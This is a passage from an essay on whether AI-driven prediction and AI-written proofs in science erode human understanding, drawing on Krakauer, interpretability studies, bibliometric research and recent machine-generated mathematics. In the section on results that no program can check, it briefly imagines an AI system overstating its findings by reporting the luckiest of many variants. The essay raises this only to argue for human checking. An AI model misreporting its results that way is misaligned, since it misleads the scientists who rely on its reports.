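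Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to design choices. Vafa's team divided space into 7,000 bins in each direction and gave each bin an arbitrary code, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Liu's team used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so the network would learn to correct small errors before they built up.

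What the network learned depended on how many earlier positions it was given. With 100, Liu and colleagues could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, they could read the force better than the dimensions, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. Two positions a moment apart give a planet's location and velocity, which is all that Newton's law requires. A network given a longer record can fit a curve to it without computing forces.

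This fits Krakauer's suggestion to Rutt that the way to get scientific revolutions from machine learning might be to "hobble" the networks. It also supports his warning, because the network that fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, made more accurate long-range predictions than the one that represented forces, as Newton did. A developer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen the network that fitted ellipses.

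Still, Liu's team knew the answer in advance. They chose two positions because Newton's law needs two, and looked for forces because they knew forces mattered. They acknowledge this, and say that a truly autonomous "AI physicist" would need a way to search a network for laws nobody has thought of. Finding the force inside a network also doesn't prove that the network uses it, which is why Vafa's team had tested behaviour on a new task.

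### Networks as objects of study

People can also learn from a network without extracting an equation. Nielsen (2023), in *How is AI impacting science?*, agrees that AlphaFold, with 93 million parameters, is not a theory in the usual sense, but he suggests investigating trained networks by studying their behavior or their internal workings. Jumper similarly thinks people must derive their own understanding from AlphaFold's output.

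Nielsen's example of watching is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. In 2019, soon after DeepMind published AlphaZero's games, the world's top player, Magnus Carlsen, changed his style in ways that resembled the program's. Playing White, he advanced his king's-side edge pawn early in the game more than four times as often as before. He lost no classical games that year and gained 37 rating points, while most of the top ten lost points. Nobody can be sure how much of this came from AlphaZero. Carlsen could also have copied the moves without knowing why they worked.

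Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach AlphaZero's ideas directly to human players. They developed a way to extract concepts from AlphaZero, including some that may go beyond human knowledge, and chose chess positions to illustrate each one. Four top grandmasters worked on these positions, and all four got better at solving them. With so few players, it's hard to tell whether they learned the concepts or got used to the puzzles.

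The players learned from the puzzles without a verbal explanation. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*, their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas explicitly, though it was difficult to tell how completely. This matters because Krakauer's definition of understanding requires that people can communicate what they understand. A grandmaster can win with a hunch, but scientists have to explain their methods to colleagues. Most sciences also have no equivalent of a chess puzzle.

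As an example of opening a network up, Nielsen describes a small transformer that Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum trained to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. At first it memorised the examples and failed on others. After much more training on the same examples, it suddenly did well on new ones. Nanda and Lieberum spent weeks taking it apart and found that it had learned to turn each number into a rotation and combine the rotations. The training penalised large weights, which favoured this method because it needed smaller weights than memorising did. Nielsen calls this a mechanical version of Ockham's razor.

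Krakauer would welcome this work. He pointed out to Rutt that engineers built steam engines first and physicists developed thermodynamics by studying them, and asked what the equivalent theory for language models would be. But researchers can understand a network without understanding more about what it models. Nanda and Lieberum learned a surprising fact about a transformer but nothing new about addition. Nielsen says that nobody knows whether AlphaFold contains simple principles of protein structure.

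Scientists can also avoid the problem of extraction by starting with a model that people can read. Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), by Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl, sets out a three-step programme in which AI helps to constrain scientific models, then to build them, and finally to interpret them. The models Macke works with are often mechanistic, meaning each part stands for something in the world. A classic example is the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which has four variables and explains a nerve impulse by sodium rushing into the cell and potassium flowing out more slowly.

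Macke is known for a technique that helps constrain such models. Researchers run a mechanistic model many times with different settings and train a neural network on the results. Given a recording from a real cell, the network estimates which settings could have produced it. The network may be opaque, but it is only used to fit the theory, which stays readable. This seems a more promising division of labour than Krakauer's for subjects where scientists already have some idea of the mechanism. Where they have none, the AI would have to propose a mechanism, which might be too large for anyone to follow.

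### Must understanding be compact?

Everyone discussed so far accepts that understanding requires something small enough to grasp. The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor* that science can make progress without anything that simple. Newton could write simple laws for planets because their atoms don't matter to their orbits. Physicists call this separation of scales. Winsberg says protein folding lacks it, because hydrogen bonds, electrical forces and the surrounding water all matter and act at roughly the same scale. He says simple theories may suit some parts of reality, but he sees no reason to expect them everywhere.

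Krakauer agrees with part of this, since his "Wigner reversal" also implies that short mathematics fails in much of biology. But he disagrees about what scientists gain when a model like AlphaFold succeeds. By his definition, they gain prediction, not understanding. Winsberg's argument also applies only to the level at which scales fail to separate. Midnolin's shape may depend on thousands of interactions at once, but its discoverers could still explain in a sentence how it destroys other proteins. So biologists can have compact theories of what folded proteins do even without a compact theory of folding.

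The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a model's opacity doesn't prevent it from helping people understand something. She thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of evidence connecting the model to the world. A network that diagnoses skin cancer from photographs can help people understand the disease, because doctors have plenty of evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous. There is no comparable evidence about how faces are related to sexual orientation, so a network meant to detect orientation from faces can't help people understand it.

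Krakauer could reply that the doctors' understanding comes from medicine, not from the network. AlphaFold is a harder case for Sullivan, because excellent evidence connects it to real proteins, yet it doesn't explain why they fold. But her argument does expose a gap in Krakauer's definition. Cranmer's formula for dark matter fits on one line, yet its discoverers couldn't fully interpret it. To understand something, people seem to need both a compact description and good reason to think that its terms correspond to something real.

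Mario Krenn, a Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, worries that people might not understand even an extracted law. According to Newsroom America, he thinks computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable because he thinks physicists exist to explain the world from first principles.

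Krakauer's remedy may not prevent this. If he is right that describing the regularities of complex systems takes a very large number of variables, the smallest network that still predicts them may have a million parameters instead of a trillion, which is still too many for anyone to read. The remedy can work only where some part of the system can be described simply, as in West's research on how bodies scale with size. Krenn hopes that new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, will break difficult solutions into manageable pieces. Physicists could then check each piece, but by Krakauer's standard they would understand the solution only if they could also use its ideas on a problem the computer hadn't solved.

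## Will automated research crowd out understanding?

Even when scientists can extract a compact theory from a predictive model, someone has to want that theory enough to pay for the work. On The Jim Rutt Show in 2023, Krakauer imagined the public asking a scientist whose theories no longer had any practical use, "are you telling me that you are just no better than a metaphysician?" Rutt said more bluntly that explaining things doesn't pay anybody's bills.

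Krakauer said that advances in practice and theory alternate. Lens grinders made instruments that led to theories of optics, and engineers later built radio telescopes that extended the same principles. He expects machine learning to prompt new theories too, perhaps including a successful theory of economics.

Theory could still decline in three ways. Funders could stop paying for it, researchers could move towards problems that suit AI, or scientists could lose the skill they need to judge what AI produces.

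### Funding

There seem to be no budget figures showing that governments or foundations have cut funding for theory because prediction has become so good. Some theorists are worried, though. In October 2026, days after OpenAI published AI-written solutions to several famous problems in theoretical computer science, Canonne urged senior colleagues in that field to work out why society has been paying them (*TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, 2026). His possible answers include investigating fundamental questions for their own sake, training students, and solving industry's problems, with most of the research as a "side quest". He doesn't report any funding cuts.

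Requarth complains in *AI won't fix a broken system* that funders and policymakers seem to treat AI as a "magic accelerant" for science. If budgets stay fixed, money for AI has to come from other spending, but it needn't come from theory. A theorist mostly needs a salary, so a funder would save little by cutting theory.

AI companies don't fit well with Krakauer's premise that society pays mainly for what is useful. OpenAI and Anthropic have put a great deal of computing into pure mathematics with no obvious customers. Even if they do this largely to show what their models can do, they are still funding theory, though not efforts to help people understand the results.

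### The choice of problems

There is much more evidence about what researchers choose to study. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, is the largest study and was published in *Nature* in January 2026. (James Evans, a co-author, is also affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute.) They examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Using a language model to classify papers by title and abstract, they identified 310,957 (0.75%) that used AI.

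Individual scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times more papers, receive 4.84 times more citations and lead their first project 1.37 years earlier than those who don't.

To measure breadth, the team used another model to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers. These act as coordinates, so papers on similar topics sit close together. For a batch of *n* papers at points *pᵢ*, they calculated what they call the knowledge extent:

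$$\text{KE} = \max_{1 \le i \le n} \lVert p_i - c \rVert, \qquad c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Here *c* is the centre of the batch, and KE is the distance from *c* to the farthest paper. The median KE was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers had a smaller KE in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to engage with one another.

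Hao and colleagues found that the amount of available data affected which topics attracted AI, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority made almost no difference. They worry that this pulls science away from "foundational questions" and towards "operational ones", because data are often scarcest on how natural phenomena began.

The astrobiologist Sara Walker gives an example in *The Death Of The Scientist* (2025). AlphaFold works well on proteins made from the 20 or so amino acids found in life on Earth. Meteorites contain hundreds of amino acids, and someone interested in the origin of life might want to know what proteins made from those would look like, but the data to train a model on them don't exist. A young biochemist choosing between the two topics has a career reason to pick the first.

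The 4.63% compares AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Papers that share a method, whether AI or electron microscopy, may also sit closer together simply because their abstracts mention the same things. Most of the evidence comes from before language models became common, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

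More importantly, they measured topics and citations, not understanding. A field could study fewer topics and understand them better. The researchers acknowledge that overlapping work may help with replication and bring practical solutions sooner.

Newer surveys and usage records cover the period that Hao's team could only outline. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. Nearly half use AI every day. On average they report saving almost seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. Nearly half have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble's (2026) interview with Codreanu, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. The scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions and substantial time spent checking AI output.

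In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji of OpenAI analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics. When exploring new directions, these scientists often asked AI to suggest what to investigate. Once working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked AI to refine or evaluate it. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's summary, *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used AI most where it already performed well, not on the problems they considered hardest.

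All three studies come from companies that sell AI, and they record what scientists do or say they do. None tested whether the scientists understood their subject better or worse as a result. The experiment in which four chess grandmasters studied AlphaZero's ideas comes closer, because it checked whether they could use those ideas in new positions.

Still, the backlog could weaken Krakauer's argument. A laboratory with a thousand untested hypotheses and time for ten experiments needs some way to choose, and a good theory can rule out most of the hypotheses without testing them. Abundant predictions could therefore make theory more valuable. But an opaque model can also rank hypotheses, and midnolin's discoverers used AlphaFold this way. Whether theory gains or loses value will depend on whether it selects hypotheses better than such models do, and that probably differs from field to field.

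### Not noticing the loss

In his 2020 essay, which Mind Matters quotes, Krakauer described a choice between two kinds of knowledge. People can make that choice only if they can tell which kind they have, but the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett think scientists may give up understanding without noticing.

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes four roles that scientists hope AI could fill: digesting the literature, standing in for human research subjects, analysing datasets too large for people to handle, and judging papers and grant applications. Each role appeals because it promises to make up for a human weakness, such as limited time or bias. But relying on AI in these roles can encourage "illusions of understanding", in which people believe they understand more about the world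 than they do.

They describe three of these illusions. A researcher with an accurate model may mistake its accuracy for an explanation. Researchers across a field may believe they are exploring every reasonable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test. And scientists may treat a tool as neutral when it reflects its builders' views and the data they used. The second illusion would make it hard for researchers in a field to notice the narrowing that Hao's team looked for.

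This argument comes from psychology rather than from measurements of scientists, and no study seems to have tested researchers' judgment before and after they came to rely on AI. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, against 2.89 in other teams. The gap in established scientists was much smaller, at 3.58 against 4.01. If junior scientists learn to judge results by doing the routine work, fewer of them are now getting the practice. The juniors who did use AI were more likely to go on to lead a project, but that is weak evidence of how well they can spot a mistake.

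In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Mohseni (2026) proposes a test for what scientists can safely delegate. The scientific community must still be able to explain, defend and contest the results, and must keep the skills to do so. Accountable people must also decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. The test is meant to apply even if AI is better than people at every step of research, which is no longer a remote possibility in mathematics.

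### When AI writes the proof

Krakauer warned about models that forecast without explaining. An AI that writes proofs, however, seems to supply the understanding he feared losing, because a person can in principle read each step of a proof.

People can now know that a theorem is true without knowing why. Many AI-written proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A proof that passes is correct even if nobody has followed it. The Economist's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) reports that many such proofs are too big for people to digest.

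On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method can find even slightly better approximate answers than the best ones known. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human.

Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving that conjecture for as long as he had known her. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes her first reactions to the paper. She found it so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and it relied on a recursive construction that she called "alien craziness". When she needed to know what one component was supposed to do, she asked OpenAI's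 model Astra, which pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper. She still thinks there may be another proof with a more natural construction.

If she looked for it, she would be seeking understanding in Krakauer's sense, because the conjecture's truth is no longer in doubt. By Mohseni's test, mathematicians couldn't yet explain or defend the result, though a day is a short time to read a major proof.

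A case from November went better. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. If weight is cable length, for example, the tree joins a group of towns with the least cable. Computer scientists had long wanted a method that takes time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. The best one they had was slower by a factor that grows extremely slowly and is no more than about 4 for any network that could physically exist. Removing it will have almost no practical benefit for engineers. The problem mattered because people wanted to know whether the factor was necessary.

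In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song show how to find a minimum spanning tree in linear time without using randomness. In their account, which Aaronson (2026) quotes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", using the model 6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the work, then simplified and clarified it.

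Simplifying and clarifying a correct result lets people teach and reuse it. So automated research doesn't have to crowd out understanding, even when the ideas come from a machine. But it does change where human effort goes, and there may be too few experts to keep up. Three experts digested one paper, whereas OpenAI released 372 results in a day. Khanna, Putterman and Song also learned their trade by solving problems themselves. It is unclear whether students who start by tidying AI's proofs will become as good at clarifying results.

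One response is to have AI do the explaining as well. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) want to turn aims such as understanding and curiosity into objectives that a computer can pursue. But they want these objectives to be "nonanthropocentric", so a machine might meet them without any person understanding anything. To serve Krakauer's purpose, an objective would have to reward explanations that people can learn from.

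### Results that no program can check

Most of science has nothing like Lean. Suppose an AI system spends a week on experiments and then reports a new way of training neural networks that cuts their errors by 10%. No program can certify that claim, and the write-up may make the result sound better than it is.

A scientist reading the report has to ask whether the old method was tuned as carefully as the new one, whether the AI ran fifty variants and reported the luckiest, and whether the gain would hold in a larger model. No list of such questions is complete, so knowing which ones to ask requires understanding how training works and how it usually goes wrong.

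Another AI could do some of this checking, and repeating an experiment catches many errors without much theory. But a second model may miss the same errors as the first, and someone has to decide which experiments are worth repeating. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the expected surge of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. As long as people have to do part of that validation, they have a practical reason to maintain scientific understanding.

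### Aliens, chess and watches

Krakauer's latest answer would apply even if people weren't needed for research. In November 2026, he and Christopher Kempes asked in Nautilus what scientists would do if an alien civilisation landed on Earth already knowing everything the scientists hoped to discover. They argue that scientists would still have plenty to do. People would have to learn to communicate with the aliens and then learn what they know, which might take generations. Some of the aliens' knowledge might not overlap with ours at all, and people would have to debate what the differences mean. Kempes and Krakauer think superhuman AI would leave scientists in much the same position.

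They add three cases in which people kept doing something after machines had surpassed them.

- Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, yet more people play chess than ever. Chess.com has passed 150 million members, and grandmasters use the programs as coaches.
- A fast car could cover a marathon course in about 12 minutes. Sebastian Sawe took 1 hour, 59 minutes and 30 seconds in London, and nobody thinks any less of him for it.
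- In 1969 Seiko introduced a quartz watch far more accurate than any mechanical one. The Swiss industry nearly collapsed, then recovered by making ever more intricate mechanical watches, many with parts whose only purpose is to show off the watchmaker's skill.

Science resembles these activities in that nobody can understand gravity for someone else, just as nobody can run a marathon for them. If understanding is worth having for its own sake, a machine that has it first doesn't take it away from anyone.

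The comparison is weaker when it comes to funding. Chess players and watchmakers depend on fans, sponsors and rich customers, while most theorists depend on public money and teaching. The watch industry survived by turning a necessity into a luxury, after a crisis that wiped out much of it. If theory went the same way, it would survive on a much smaller scale, which is close to what Krakauer feared in 2023. Science also differs from chess because a discovery can be made only once, while every game is new. A physicist who works out for herself something a machine published last year may enjoy it enormously, but she is working through a known result, as a student does.

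The alien visitors are therefore a better comparison than the watch. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang imagined something similar in a short story that *Nature* published in 2000. In the story, enhanced "metahumans" have taken over research, and the ordinary scientists who haven't quit interpret the metahumans' papers and take apart their devices. The narrator insists that this work still adds to human knowledge, partly because metahumans may overlook applications that matter only to ordinary people. The work is respectable, but sadder than what Kempes and Krakauer describe.

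They also argue that the long-term benefits of understanding are impossible to predict. This argument doesn't rest on human effort, and it gives a funder who accepts it a practical reason to support theory, even when a model already supplies the answers needed now.

### The case from usefulness

People who build AI for science would say that all this undervalues the answers AI can provide. Demis Hassabis told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to end disease within a decade or so. If he is even partly right, people would die while scientists waited for a theory, and a patient with a fatal illness has little reason to care whether anyone understands the model that designed the drug.

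Krakauer doesn't ask anyone to wait for an explanation before using a good prediction, and medicine has rarely waited for one. The case for using such predictions is very strong, but it doesn't justify giving up on theory. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Researchers had stayed curious about the drug even though it was already useful, and their explanation later helped chemists design newer painkillers.

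Advocates also expect AI to free people for deeper questions. In *The Eternal Complement*, an essay that Wallstreetcn (2026) translated into Chinese, Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski of OpenAI argue that as AI makes ideas easier to carry out, the scarce skill may become taste, a sense of which questions are worth asking. They add that AI may later produce ideas faster than laboratories and factories can handle. They think human curiosity will still be valuable then, partly because different people and groups bring a creative variety that would be hard to replace with machines.

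That may turn out to be true, but early signs are mixed. The scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed put most of the time they saved back into research, and many said AI had given them insights from other fields. But they also reported the shift towards safer questions, the opposite of what the advocates promise. Scientists spend the hours they save on whatever will help them win the next grant or promotion. If Hao and colleagues are right about careers, that currently means publishing more papers on subjects with plenty of data.
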